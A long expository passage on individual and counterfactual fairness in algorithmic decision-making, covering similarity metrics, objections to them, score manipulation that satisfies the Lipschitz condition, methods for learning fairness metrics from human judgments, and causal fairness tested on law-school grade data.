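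Fleisher cites an argument by B. Johnson and Jordan that a distance-based rule of treating like cases alike would forbid sharp legal cutoffs such as a minimum driving age. As with the fixed cutoff on test scores, the Lipschitz condition permits an age limit only if the metric puts people on opposite sides of it at distance 1, even if they were born a day apart. A legislator could define such a metric, but it would then be based on the age limit and could not serve as an independent test of it.

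### Features that mean different things in different groups

Even if everyone agreed on features, weights and scale, the records might measure the intended qualities better for some people than for others. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish a construct space from an observed space. The construct space contains the qualities a decision should depend on and a distance that correctly captures similarity for the task. The observed space contains what an institution can measure. A college might care about grit (perseverance towards a goal) but have only a survey in which applicants describe themselves. An employer might want to know how well applicants understand a job but see only their years of experience.

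Friedler and colleagues define fairness as giving similar decisions to people who are close in the construct space, meaning that they have similar qualities. An institution can compare only people's records, so it needs an assumption about how records relate to qualities. One such assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the distance between any two people's records is close to the distance between their qualities. Under this assumption, treating people with similar records similarly also treats people with similar qualities similarly, with a small extra error.

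In the admissions example, preparation belongs to the construct space and the score to the observed space. The assumption holds for Q and R, who belong to the same group, but fails for any comparison with P, so all of the distortion affects comparisons between groups. Friedler and colleagues call it structural bias when measurement distorts distances between groups more than distances within them. As a real example, they cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT function differently for African-American test takers. Random measurement error is less troublesome because standard statistical methods can deal with it.

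A fixed correction would repair the admissions example, but some distortions are harder to undo. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority culture that steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented students towards finance, while the majority culture does the reverse. An organization that looks for talent among finance students will select the more talented students from the majority but the less talented ones from the minority. Adding points to every minority applicant would not help, because studying finance is evidence of more talent in the majority and less in the minority.

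Friedler and colleagues conclude that no procedure can guarantee individual fairness when there is structural bias. They classify Dwork and colleagues as assuming that what you see is what you get, because the metric would otherwise be unknowable. They allow one exception, for cases where someone supplies the mapping from qualities to records by other means. A university that knew about the ten missing points could add them back, and Dwork and colleagues explicitly allow such adjustments. The impossibility therefore comes from not knowing the distortion. Causal metrics are meant to supply the missing mapping with a model of how each record came about.

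Another way to estimate the distortion is to assume that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the relevant quality, which Friedler and colleagues call the "we're all equal" assumption. If that is true of preparation, the difference between the groups' average scores measures the disadvantage. But suppose average scores differ by 14 points, of which 10 come from the test and 4 from a real difference in preparation. A university that assumes equal preparation will add 14 points and overcorrect by 4. It cannot determine from the scores alone whether the right correction is 10 or 14.

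The assumption can also express a moral choice. An admissions office might accept that preparation differs between groups but attribute the difference to schools the applicants did not choose, and decide to disregard it. Friedler and colleagues point out that a college could try to select for ability at the time of admission, for potential at birth, or for the ability applicants would have had with equal class backgrounds. Each choice gives a different construct space. Better measurement can show how well a score reflects one of these qualities, but not which of them a college should reward.

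### Whether similar treatment can define fairness

Fleisher argues that because individual fairness depends on a metric, it cannot be the definition of fairness and should not replace other tests. He makes four objections, and the first applies even if the metric is perfect.

If fairness simply meant treating similar people similarly, no decision that did so could be unfair. But rejecting every college applicant passes this test, and applicants who would have done well can reasonably complain of unfairness. Fleisher's other example is a system that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending and gives similar scores to similar people, until its makers raise everybody's score by the same large amount for no reason. He concludes that similar treatment is at most necessary for fairness. (An equal increase preserves differences, but it can violate the log-ratio version of the condition. Raising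 two people's chances of detention from 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.9 increases the log ratio from 0.22 to 0.69, because the first person becomes twice as likely as the second to go free.)

A defender could say that these decisions are wrong without being unfair. Fleisher answers that fairness usually requires a justification for how one treats people, and that a theory permitting such decisions would be of little use for making algorithms ethical. A better reply is to make a narrower claim for similar treatment. Dwork and colleagues set out to prevent discrimination, and Räz observes that rejecting everyone need not put any group at a relative disadvantage. Rejecting everyone would also badly hurt a college that needs students, but this protects applicants only as far as the college's interests coincide with theirs. The objection shows that similar treatment is not a complete definition of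 fairness, though it can still serve as one constraint among others.

Fleisher also objects that a metric learned from human judgments could contain the prejudice it was supposed to prevent. Researchers who ask people how similar two individuals are expect errors, and hope to remove them by averaging many answers. This works if the errors are independent. Suppose that 100 judges each make a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and all overestimate the distance between members of different races by 5 points. Averaging reduces the random error to about 1 point but leaves the shared error at 5. Fleisher cites decades of psychological research as evidence that people share systematic biases, including biases about race and gender that they may not be aware of.

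This is a risk rather than a demonstrated failure, since the research concerns human judgment in general and not any particular learned metric. Fleisher also grants that all moral reasoning relies on fallible human judgment. He proposes also checking decisions with group statistics, which can reveal bias that no single comparison would show. A metric written by a regulator would need the same check, because regulators' judgment is fallible too.

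The third objection is that the metric presupposes the moral judgments it should guide. Applying the Lipschitz condition requires knowing which differences between people are relevant, and a difference should count as relevant only if it is fair to take it into account.

Fleisher illustrates the difficulty with two universities. The first trains an admissions system on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The system learns to prefer white applicants to black applicants with otherwise equivalent records, and its predictions of success are accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The second university adds points to black applicants' SAT scores because the test may be biased and these applicants typically have less access to test preparation. Its system learns to treat a black applicant who scored 1250 as similar to a white applicant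 who scored 1400. Each system satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric that accounts for race, and the condition gives no reason to prefer one metric to the other.

Part of the difference between these cases is factual. If the test understates black applicants' ability, the added points correct the measurement. But accuracy cannot fully explain the difference, because the first university's predictions are accurate too. Because accuracy is not enough, it is also hard to borrow a metric from elsewhere. Dwork and colleagues suggest starting from AALIM, an IBM project that helped cardiologists find patients with similar conditions. Fleisher replies that a system built for diagnosis is unlikely to contain the moral judgments that a fairness metric needs.

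The best reply concedes that moral judgment comes first and defends the metric as a way of recording it. A metric collects people's judgments about particular comparisons, and checking the Lipschitz condition then reveals decisions that conflict with them. Dwork and colleagues add that institutions already use metrics, openly or not, and should publish them. A college that counts family wealth against applicants would then have to say so, and others could object. Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, draws on Rawls to suggest that people who jointly agree to a metric have at least an initial reason to accept its results.

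Publishing the metric makes disagreement visible but does not resolve it. *Individual Fairness in Online Classification* (Bechavod, 2023) lists disagreement about who is similarly situated for a given task as one of the practical obstacles. Räz also questions why an institution should disclose its moral choices through a metric rather than some other requirement. On this reply, the metric is therefore useful, but as a record of decisions about fairness that people have reached by other means.

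Fleisher's last objection is that some tasks have no accurate metric. A metric gives each pair of people a single number, so it has to combine all the relevant values on one scale. Some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure for trading one off against another. In Fleisher's example, an admissions committee must choose between Bridget and Claire, who both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee cannot decide. Claire then retakes the SAT and scores 1320, which improves her application, but the committee reasonably remains undecided.

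To turn this into a problem for metrics, Fleisher introduces Alice, an ideal student, and measures everyone's distance from her:

1. The committee cannot choose between Bridget and Claire, so they are equally far from Alice.
2. It still cannot choose after the retest, so Bridget and the improved Claire are also equally far from Alice.
3. The improved Claire is closer to Alice than Claire was before.

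No three numbers satisfy all of these statements, since the first two make Claire's distance the same before and after the retest.

The objection's weak point is its inference that two students are equally far from the ideal if the committee cannot choose between them. Fleisher himself argues that being unable to choose between two options does not make them equally good, so a defender can reject this inference. A metric could put Bridget at 0.102 from the ideal, Claire at 0.105 and the improved Claire at 0.100. The Lipschitz condition would then limit how differently the college treats them, without requiring it to rank them. The remaining objection is that nothing in the committee's values explains why Bridget's distance should be 0.102 rather than 0.098.

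That arbitrariness is easier to handle than an impossibility. A regulator could list several defensible metrics and require the condition to hold under all of them, which is equivalent to using the smallest listed distance for each pair of people. The drawback is that adding a metric can tighten the constraint but never loosen it. Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking of similarity, which would avoid false precision but lose information about how large the differences between people are.

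### Gerrymandering a fair score

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness partly because statistical parity, which requires equal rates of each outcome across groups, is easy to manipulate. A firm could interview the right number of minority candidates but deliberately choose unqualified ones. Räz proves that individual fairness can be manipulated in a related way, by changing a score so that it harms one group more than another but still satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

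The proof uses deterministic scores and measures the distance between two scores by their difference. The Lipschitz condition only limits how far apart scores may be, so it still holds after any change that never increases the difference between two scores. One such change lowers every score in an interval to the interval's lower end and lowers all higher scores by the interval's length. For the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, scores inside it become 0.4, scores above it drop by 0.1, and scores below it stay the same.

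Räz assumes that group a has at least as large a share of its members as group b at every score in the interval, and that both groups have the same share above it. If the interval runs from t to t', the average score of a group falls by

∫ (r − t) f(r) dr + (t' − t) · P(R > t'),

where R is the score, f is its density in the group, and the integral runs over the interval. The second term is the same for both groups. The first is at least as large for group a, and strictly larger if group a has a higher density somewhere in the interval, apart from isolated points. Group a then loses more on average.

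An invented example with ten people in each group shows the effect:

| Score before | Score after | People in group a | People in group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 |

Both groups start with an average score of 0.44. Afterwards, group a averages 0.38 and group b averages 0.40. No two people's scores are further apart than before, so if the original score satisfied the Lipschitz condition, the new one does too.

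A second manipulation reverses the order of scores within an interval. Folding the scale between 0.5 and 0.6 leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and lowers a score of 0.6 to 0.4. The two candidates are still 0.1 apart, but the less suitable one now ranks higher. The condition permits this because distance doesn't depend on which score is higher. Under the same assumptions about the groups, folding the interval produces twice the difference in average losses that collapsing it does.

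Both manipulations give the same new score to everyone who had the same old one, so they cannot treat a member of group a differently from a member of group b with an equal score. They work only where the groups' scores have different distributions, and they also hurt members of group b who fall in or above the chosen interval. Checking group averages would reveal the difference they create. Requiring the new score to preserve the old order would rule out folding but not collapsing an interval, which never places a lower-scoring person above a higher-scoring one. Räz notes that this second kind of change can also happen without any intention to harm, for example when an institution normalizes its scores or groups them into risk categories.

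## Learning the metric from human judgments and data

People who cannot write down a similarity metric may still be able to judge particular cases. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, give the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit person, whose records look very different but whose risks of stroke may be similar. A doctor could recognize this without a formula. From 2018 on, researchers developed methods that do not need a causal model. Several use such judgments, and others start from recorded data and a list of differences to ignore.

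### A few distances and many comparisons

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) relies on a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter answers questions about particular people, either comparisons (whether a is closer to b or to c) or distance questions (the number d(a, b)), and does not have to describe the metric. Ilvento expects the latter to be much harder, partly because the answers have to be consistent with one another, so the method uses as few distance questions as possible.

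It takes advantage of the fact that only overestimates are dangerous. If an estimated distance is too small, the classifier treats two people more alike than it has to, but it still satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the true metric. Ilvento calls an estimate that never overstates distances, beyond a small error α, a submetric. The triangle inequality supplies one. Pick a reference person r and define

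d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

This is never larger than d(x, y), and it requires only each person's distance from r. Ilvento finds these distances in three steps:

1. Sort everyone by distance from r, using comparisons.
2. Ask the arbiter for the distances of the first and last person in the sorted list.
3. If the two answers differ by more than α, split the list in half and repeat step 2 on each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that stretch the first person's distance.

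A population of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs. Sorting the people takes about 10,000 comparisons, and for a fixed α the number of distance questions grows only logarithmically with population size.

Comparing everyone with a single reference person loses information. Suppose the arbiter takes the distance between two applicants to be the difference in their preparation divided by 100, and the reference is R from the admissions example, whose preparation is 80. Applicants with preparation of 70 and 90 are both 0.1 from R, so the submetric puts them at distance zero and the university would have to give them the same chances, although they are really 0.2 apart. Adding P, whose preparation is 70, as a second reference and using the larger of the two estimates restores the distance of 0.2. Ilvento proves that the underestimate for a pair is at most twice the distance from the reference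 to the nearer of the two people, so a random set of references works well if most people are close to at least one of them. To cover people outside the sample, Ilvento assumes that an algorithm can learn to predict from a new person's record whether that person is within certain distances of each reference.

Even a valid submetric can contradict the arbiter's comparisons. The arbiter may judge individual a to be closer to b than to c, while the submetric puts a closer to c. This does not violate the Lipschitz condition, but Ilvento points out that it can still seem unfair. For example, a tax system could treat the richest and the poorest alike and the middle class differently.

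### Pairs that should be treated alike

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) use pairwise judgments instead of distances. They show someone a pair of people, A and B, and offer four answers: the two should be treated alike, A should do at least as well as B, B should do at least as well as A, or there is no constraint. A similarity metric cannot express the second or third answer, because distance is the same in both directions. Such an answer would prevent a folded score, like the one Räz constructed, from ranking the less suitable of the two people higher.

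The answers may be inconsistent, within one person's set or between people. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate randomized classifier that roughly respects them. If x' should do at least as well as x, the classifier may still give x a chance up to γ higher. Anything above γ counts as a violation, and the average violation, weighted by the share of people who asked for each constraint, may not exceed η. Jung and colleagues prove that the algorithm comes close to the best such classifier, given a method that solves ordinary classification problems. They also prove that with enough data the average violation in the population is close to the average in the sample. Neither result gives a guarantee for individual pairs that nobody was asked about.

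Researchers tested the method on 43 undergraduates, using records of 5,829 criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants and said whether the two should receive the same prediction about reoffending. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal history, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. They asked for equal treatment in 1,432 of the 2,150 cases. For each student, the algorithm then found the model with the lowest error rate that satisfied that student's constraints.

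Without constraints, the error rate was 0.32. The most demanding constraints raised it to 0.5, no better than guessing. With γ at 0.3, error rates differed by nearly 8 percentage points even among students who had each set about 16 constraints. Some students' constraints barely reduced accuracy, while the model could satisfy other students' constraints only by making its predictions largely random.

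The experiment shows that judges can disagree greatly about who should be treated alike, and that their disagreement affects the classifier. It does not test whether any of the students were right. Jung and colleagues measured the error rates on the same records they used for training, and they note that the students had no stake in the decisions. Each student saw only 50 of about 17 million possible pairs.

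### Learning from reported violations

A regulator might be able to recognize unfairness on seeing it but not define it beforehand. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) study a learner that makes decisions in rounds. In each round a lender, for example, sees k applicants, gives each a probability of getting a loan, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The regulator then names every pair of applicants whose probabilities differed by more than the true distance allows, but doesn't say by how much.

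The method assumes that the true distance is a Mahalanobis distance, which is a straight-line distance after stretching, shrinking and combining the recorded features. Its square has the form

d(x, x')² = (x − x')ᵀ G (x − x'),

where x and x' are now lists of features and G is a matrix of weights. The learner has to discover G. In each round it estimates the distances and picks the most profitable probabilities that the estimates permit. If the regulator then names a pair, the estimate for that pair was too large. If the learner went right up to the estimated limit and the regulator did not object, the estimate was not too large.

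Gillen and colleagues prove that, with k applicants per round and m features, the number of rounds with violations larger than ε is at most proportional to k²m² log(m/ε), however long the system runs. The total reward lost compared with the best fair policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. With 10 applicants and 20 features, k²m² is already 40,000, so the guarantee could allow a very long period of unfair decisions. It also covers only applicants in the same round. The regulator must know each applicant's probability of being selected, because the final decisions alone do not reveal these violations.

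In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020), the auditor reports only one violation at a time, and similarity no longer has to be a Mahalanobis distance or even a metric.

### A guarantee for large sets of pairs

Kim and colleagues, whose method limits the average gap in treatment within each of many sets of pairs, need numerical distances for only a small random sample. A panel of experts might supply these, and individual answers may be wrong as long as they are right on average. If the average gap in a set may exceed the average distance by at most τ, the number of sampled distances needed is roughly proportional to

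log(number of sets) / (γτ²),

where γ is now the smallest share of sampled pairs that falls in any one set. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of answers needed, and protecting sets half as large doubles it.

When the people in a set are similar, a bound on the average gap in treatment limits how many pairs can be treated very differently. Nobody has to know in advance which sets contain similar people. For example, if the average distance in a set is 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.03, the average gap in treatment is at most 0.05, so at most a quarter of the pairs can have a gap of 0.2 or more.

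The approach works even if the metric is too complicated to learn, because the algorithm does not reconstruct it. The experts can also consider information that the classifier lacks, such as race. However, the approach protects a small group only if some sufficiently large set in the collection reveals the group's mistreatment.

### Removing sensitive directions

A different approach is to specify which differences between people should not count. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, represent each person or text as a list of numbers φ, often taken from inside a neural network. In their first method, FACE, someone supplies groups of examples that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. In language processing these might be people's names, or word pairs such as "king" and "queen". FACE assumes that

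φ = Mu + Nv + noise,

where u contains the sensitive attributes, v contains the relevant ones, and the matrices M and N describe how each affects the numbers. Within a group of comparable examples v hardly varies, so most of the remaining variation comes from u. FACE finds the main directions of this variation and removes them from the distance:

d(x, x') = ‖(I − Π)(φ − φ')‖.

Here Π is a projection that keeps the part of a difference along the sensitive directions, I − Π keeps the rest, and the double bars mean length. Mukherjee and colleagues use the square of this distance. Two people who differ only along a sensitive direction are at distance zero.

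The choice of sensitive direction matters a great deal in the admissions example. Each record is a pair (A, X) of group and score, so P is (0, 70), Q is (1, 60) and R is (1, 70). If someone declares P and Q comparable, the sensitive direction is their difference, (1, −10). If they instead list only the protected attribute as sensitive, the direction is (1, 0).

| Pair | Nothing removed | (1, 0) removed | (1, −10) removed |
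|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| P and R | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Q and R | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Removing (1, 0) gives the difference in scores, and removing (1, −10) gives the difference in preparation divided by about 10. The same formula therefore produces either of the two distances that give conflicting results for the three applicants.

The second method, EXPLORE, uses pairs that people have labelled as comparable or not. It assumes that someone calls a pair comparable with probability 2/(1 + e^d), where d is the squared distance between the two. This probability is 1 at d = 0, about 0.54 at d = 1 and about 0.09 at d = 3. EXPLORE finds the weights that make the labels most likely. Later researchers have also used labelled pairs to learn causal metrics.

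FACE makes better use of large groups than EXPLORE but depends more on their quality. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound on its error with one part that shrinks as the number of examples grows and another that depends on how strongly the sensitive attributes vary within the groups compared with everything else. If the sensitive attributes vary 11 times as much, this second part is 0.1. If they vary only twice as much, it is 1, the largest possible error, so the bound guarantees nothing. More data cannot compensate for groups whose members differ in relevant ways. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend EXPLORE when people disagree about which examples are comparable.

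### Training with the projected distance

Once the metric is available, a classifier must still be trained to satisfy it. SenSR (Sensitive Subspace Robustness), which Yurochkin and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this by adversarial training. An adversary changes people's records, but not the correct answers, to make the classifier's predictions as bad as possible. The adversary may move records only a limited average distance. Moves along the sensitive directions don't count toward this limit, so the classifier can withstand them only by ignoring those directions.

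SenSeI (Sensitive Set Invariance), the later method of Yurochkin and Sun, adds a separate penalty for unfairness. It minimizes

L(h) + ρR(h),

where L is the ordinary prediction loss of the classifier h, and R is the largest average change in its outputs that changes to the records can cause within a fixed average distance ε. Each training step has three parts:

1. For each person x in a small batch, search for an altered record x' that maximizes D(h(x), h(x')) − λd(x, x'), which rewards a large change in output and penalizes distance.
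2. Raise λ if the altered records are more than ε away on average, and lower it if they are closer.
3. Adjust the classifier to reduce both its prediction errors and the changes in output found in step 1.

SenSR requires similar people to have similar losses, while SenSeI requires them to have similar outputs, a stronger condition. Suppose a system predicts the occupations of two similar nurses. It gives both a 0.6 probability of being a nurse, but gives one a 0.4 probability of being a doctor and the other a 0.4 probability of being a receptionist. A standard loss that depends only on the probability of the correct answer is the same for both, so SenSR would not detect the difference, but SenSeI would. SenSeI also lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for fairness by changing ρ.

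Yurochkin and Sun compare their penalty to an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. The experiment tested one kind of change, replacing the name, whereas SenSeI searches over all changes that the metric counts as small. It can therefore find discrimination that nobody thought to test for, but only among those changes.

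### A test with simulated judges

Olson and colleagues combined several of these ideas in 2026. They learn a Mahalanobis distance from comparisons alone and, unlike Ilvento's basic method, allow the judges to make mistakes. Asked whether person i is more similar to j or to k, a judge chooses k with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = d(i, j)² − d(i, k)².

If j and k are equally far from i, the judge is equally likely to pick either. If Δ is 3, the judge picks the closer person about 95% of the time. The algorithm starts with a rough estimate of the metric and improves it in steps to fit the answers better. Olson and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true metric as the numbers of people and steps grow, provided the judges behave as the formula assumes.

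Their experiments used two synthetic datasets and three real ones, on employment, credit card default and diabetes. For each dataset they generated a random "true" metric and simulated the judges' answers from it. They then used SenSeI to train a neural network to be fair under the learned metric. To check whether it was also fair under the true metric, they searched for a nearby record on which the network does much worse and divided the loss there by the loss on the original record. An average ratio close to 1 indicates fairness.

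| Dataset | Ratio under learned metric | Ratio under true metric |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, independent features | 1.0066 | 1.0032 |
| Synthetic, correlated features | 1.0022 | 0.9962 |
| Employment | 0.9999 | 0.9980 |
| Credit card default | 0.9982 | 1.0028 |
| Diabetes | 1.0009 | 0.9995 |

The two ratios differ by at most 0.6%, so the learned metric was an adequate substitute for the true one. But the judgments were simulated, and there were far more of them than a person could realistically provide. For each synthetic dataset of 120 people, the algorithm received about 840,000 answers, roughly half of all possible comparisons. A person who answered one every ten seconds would need more than 2,300 hours. Since the metric had at most 210 unknown numbers, far fewer answers might be enough, but these results do not show how many.

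The scale of the metric is also a problem, because comparisons by themselves show only which distances are larger. The method infers how much larger from how often the judges make mistakes, so the scale depends on their uncertainty. A more consistent judge with the same views about who is similar would produce larger distances, and the Lipschitz condition would then permit larger gaps in treatment. EXPLORE has the same problem.

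### Whose judgments, and which directions

All these methods assume that the judgments or sensitive directions they start from reflect relevant similarity. Fleisher's objection that people share biases therefore applies even to methods that tolerate errors. Kim and colleagues need experts who are right on average, and Olson and colleagues treat mistakes as random deviations from a true metric, so neither method corrects a bias that all the judges share.

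Ilvento leaves the choice of arbiters to philosophy and public policy, but suggests a test for hidden bias. If an arbiter says that race should not affect a particular comparison, other arbiters can make the same comparison with race removed or changed, and should discuss it if their answer is different. Answers can also differ without bias because, as Ilvento accepts, sensitive information is sometimes essential for judging fairness. For example, an arbiter who knows about the ten-point disadvantage needs to see the applicants' groups to recognize that P and Q are equally prepared.

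When arbiters disagree slightly, Ilvento suggests using the smallest distance any of them gives, which satisfies them all. Larger disagreements call for discussion. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that people mostly agree about what is fair in many areas, and aim to record only what they agree on. The students in Jung and colleagues' study differed widely, which suggests that this approach could leave much undecided when predicting crime.

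A developer with no judges might take the average difference between two groups as the sensitive direction. In the earlier case where average scores differ by 14 points but only 10 come from the test, that direction is (1, −14). Removing it puts P at distance zero from an applicant with A = 1 and a score of 56, whose preparation is only 66. The correct direction is still (1, −10), but finding it requires knowing what produced the scores.

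## Counterfactual fairness: comparing a person with their own counterfactual

Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. It requires that a person get the same prediction they would have got with another value of the protected attribute. To determine this, it uses a causal model of how people's records came about instead of a similarity metric.

### The definition

Let A be the protected attribute, X the rest of a person's record, U the background variables and Ŷ the prediction. Write Ŷ(a', U) for the prediction that results from setting A to a' and recomputing everything that depends on it. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

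P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a', U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every record (x, a), every prediction y and every value a' that the attribute can take. The left side describes the person's predictions in their actual group, and the right side describes the same person's predictions in another group. Both sides condition on the actual record, so both use the same evidence about U.

In the admissions example, admitting applicants with probability X/100 violates counterfactual fairness, because P has a 0.7 chance of admission while P's counterfactual twin, who scores 60, has a 0.6 chance. Admitting applicants with probability (X + 10A)/100 satisfies it, because X + 10A is the applicant's preparation, which is the same in both worlds.

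The definition compares probabilities, so it allows chance to produce different results in the two worlds. Deciding every case by a coin flip is counterfactually fair, even if P would win one toss and lose the other. Kusner and colleagues considered requiring the two predictions to be equal with certainty. They preferred the weaker version, partly because they were unsure whether independent randomness is unfair. The two versions are equivalent when the prediction is a fixed function of the background variables.

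A still weaker test sets A to the same value for everybody, then to another value, and compares the overall rates of each prediction. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an example in which this test fails badly. U is 1 for half of the population and 0 for the other half. People with U = 1 get the prediction A, and people with U = 0 get 1 − A. Half of the population gets a prediction of 1 whichever value A is set to, so the test detects no unfairness, even though changing any one person's A would reverse that person's prediction. Counterfactual fairness detects the problem because it compares each person's own predictions under the two values of A.

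### The red car, in equations

Kusner and colleagues' insurer, who predicts accidents from car colour, shows why a counterfactually fair predictor may need to use race. Their linear version has two equations:

X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

X is a driver's preference for red, A is race, U is aggressiveness and Y is the accident rate.

If the insurer fits a straight line that predicts Y from X alone, its slope is

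λ = βγ Var(U) / (α² Var(A) + β² Var(U)).

A driver's prediction then changes by λα when A changes from 0 to 1, although the driver is exactly as aggressive as before. If the insurer uses both X and A, the best linear prediction is

(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU,

which does not change with race. The second term subtracts exactly what race contributed to the first.

To illustrate the size of the problem with invented numbers, let α = 2 and β = γ = 1. Suppose half of all drivers have A = 1, and U has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The slope λ is then 0.5. The table gives accident rates relative to the average, so a negative number means fewer accidents than average.

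| Race (A) | Aggressiveness (U) | Preference for red (X) | True rate (Y) | Predicted from colour | Predicted from colour and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the insurer sets prices using colour alone, it charges the calmer driver in the second row more than the aggressive driver in the third. Adding race to the inputs removes both the unfairness and the prediction error.

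That result depends on race having no effect on accidents. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a university predicts students' success after graduation, and discrimination affects that success directly, so that Y = γU + ηA. A regression on X and A reproduces Y perfectly, including the part due to discrimination, and a student's prediction changes by η when A changes from 0 to 1. To be counterfactually fair, the university has to predict from U alone and accept some error.

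A perfectly accurate predictor can therefore be counterfactually unfair. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a borrower who defaults after a prejudiced employer refuses to hire them. The borrower might have repaid if they had belonged to another group, so using the actual outcome as the prediction would violate counterfactual fairness.

Silva (2024), who helped write the 2017 paper, considers an objection to this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, which is whether a lender helps such borrowers by ignoring a risk they will still face. He replies that society could share the cost of failure, for example through public funds that reduce what a disadvantaged borrower has to lose, and that lenders could still screen out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction. This implies that a counterfactually fair score is not a forecast, and a lender who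 reads it as one will underestimate some defaults.

### Predicting from what the attribute does not affect

A descendant of A is any variable that A affects, directly or through other variables. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. The proof follows the three steps for computing a counterfactual:

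1. Inferring the background variables gives the same distribution of U for both sides of the definition, because both condition on the same record.
2. Changing A replaces only the equation for A.
3. Let W be a variable that is not a descendant of A. Neither the equation for W nor the equation for any of its causes contains A, directly or indirectly. Recomputing them with the same U therefore gives the same W.

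Any function of such variables also stays the same, so its distribution is equal in the two worlds.

The background variables qualify as inputs because no observed variable causes them. The test score X in the admissions example does not qualify, because A affects it. A predictor may still use a descendant of A if A's influence cancels out, as it does in X + 10A.

The lemma also allows a predictor to use causes of the protected attribute. A person's race does not affect their mother's race, so a predictor could use the mother's race and still be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues reply that anyone troubled by this should add the mother's race to the list of protected attributes. Silva stresses that the definition takes this list as given, because deciding what belongs on it is a value judgment.

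Background variables are unobserved, so a predictor can use them only after inferring them. Kusner and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. For each person in the training data, draw several values of U from its distribution given that person's record.
2. Fit a model that predicts the outcome Y from the drawn values of U and any recorded variables that A does not affect.
3. For a new person, infer the distribution of U from the record and report the average prediction over it.

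The averaging weakens the guarantee when U can't be determined exactly from the record. Suppose a test measures preparation exactly in one group and is pure noise in the other. A well-prepared applicant from the first group gets a high prediction. Had the same applicant been in the other group, their score would carry no information about their preparation, and the algorithm would predict from the average preparation instead. The applicant's reported prediction would therefore change with the group. The lemma doesn't rule this out because it covers a predictor that receives U itself.

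### Three levels of assumption

How much a predictor can use depends on how much its designers are willing to assume. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels.

Level 1 uses only recorded variables that are not descendants of A. The designers need to know which variables A affects, but not how. This differs from fairness through unawareness, which deletes A and keeps its descendants. But race or sex may affect nearly everything in a record, which would leave the university in the admissions example with no variables to use.

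Level 2 adds unobserved variables, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the record with some randomness. Designers choose these variables based on what they know about the field and infer their probable values from each record.

Level 3 assumes a fully deterministic model, typically one in which each recorded variable equals a function of its causes plus an error term. Subtracting the function from the recorded value gives the error term, which the predictor can then use. The equation X = U − 10A is a Level 3 assumption, and solving it for U gives the applicant's exact preparation. This level uses the most information from the record but depends most heavily on the equations, which data can never fully confirm.

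### Predicting law-school grades

Kusner and colleagues tried the approach on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They aimed to predict a student's average grade in the first year from their earlier grade average (GPA), law-school entrance test score (LSAT), race and sex. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest.

They believed that race and sex affect both GPA and LSAT score, so a Level 1 predictor had no recorded variable to use. For Level 2, they assumed that a student's knowledge, K, is independent of race and sex, and that all three affect GPA, LSAT score and first-year grade. They inferred K for each student and predicted grades from it, a method they called Fair K. For Level 3, they predicted GPA and LSAT score from race and sex, then used the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values) to predict grades,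 a method they called Fair Add.

They compared these two with a predictor that used every variable and another that left out race and sex. The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical size of the errors and gives extra weight to large ones.

| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE | Increase over Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 | – |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 | 2.4% |
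| Fair K | inferred knowledge | 0.929 | 6.4% |
| Fair Add | residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 | 5.2% |

The loss in accuracy looks small, but Silva notes that these data are very noisy. Linear regression ranks the students poorly against their true grades, so even the Full predictor had limited accuracy to lose.

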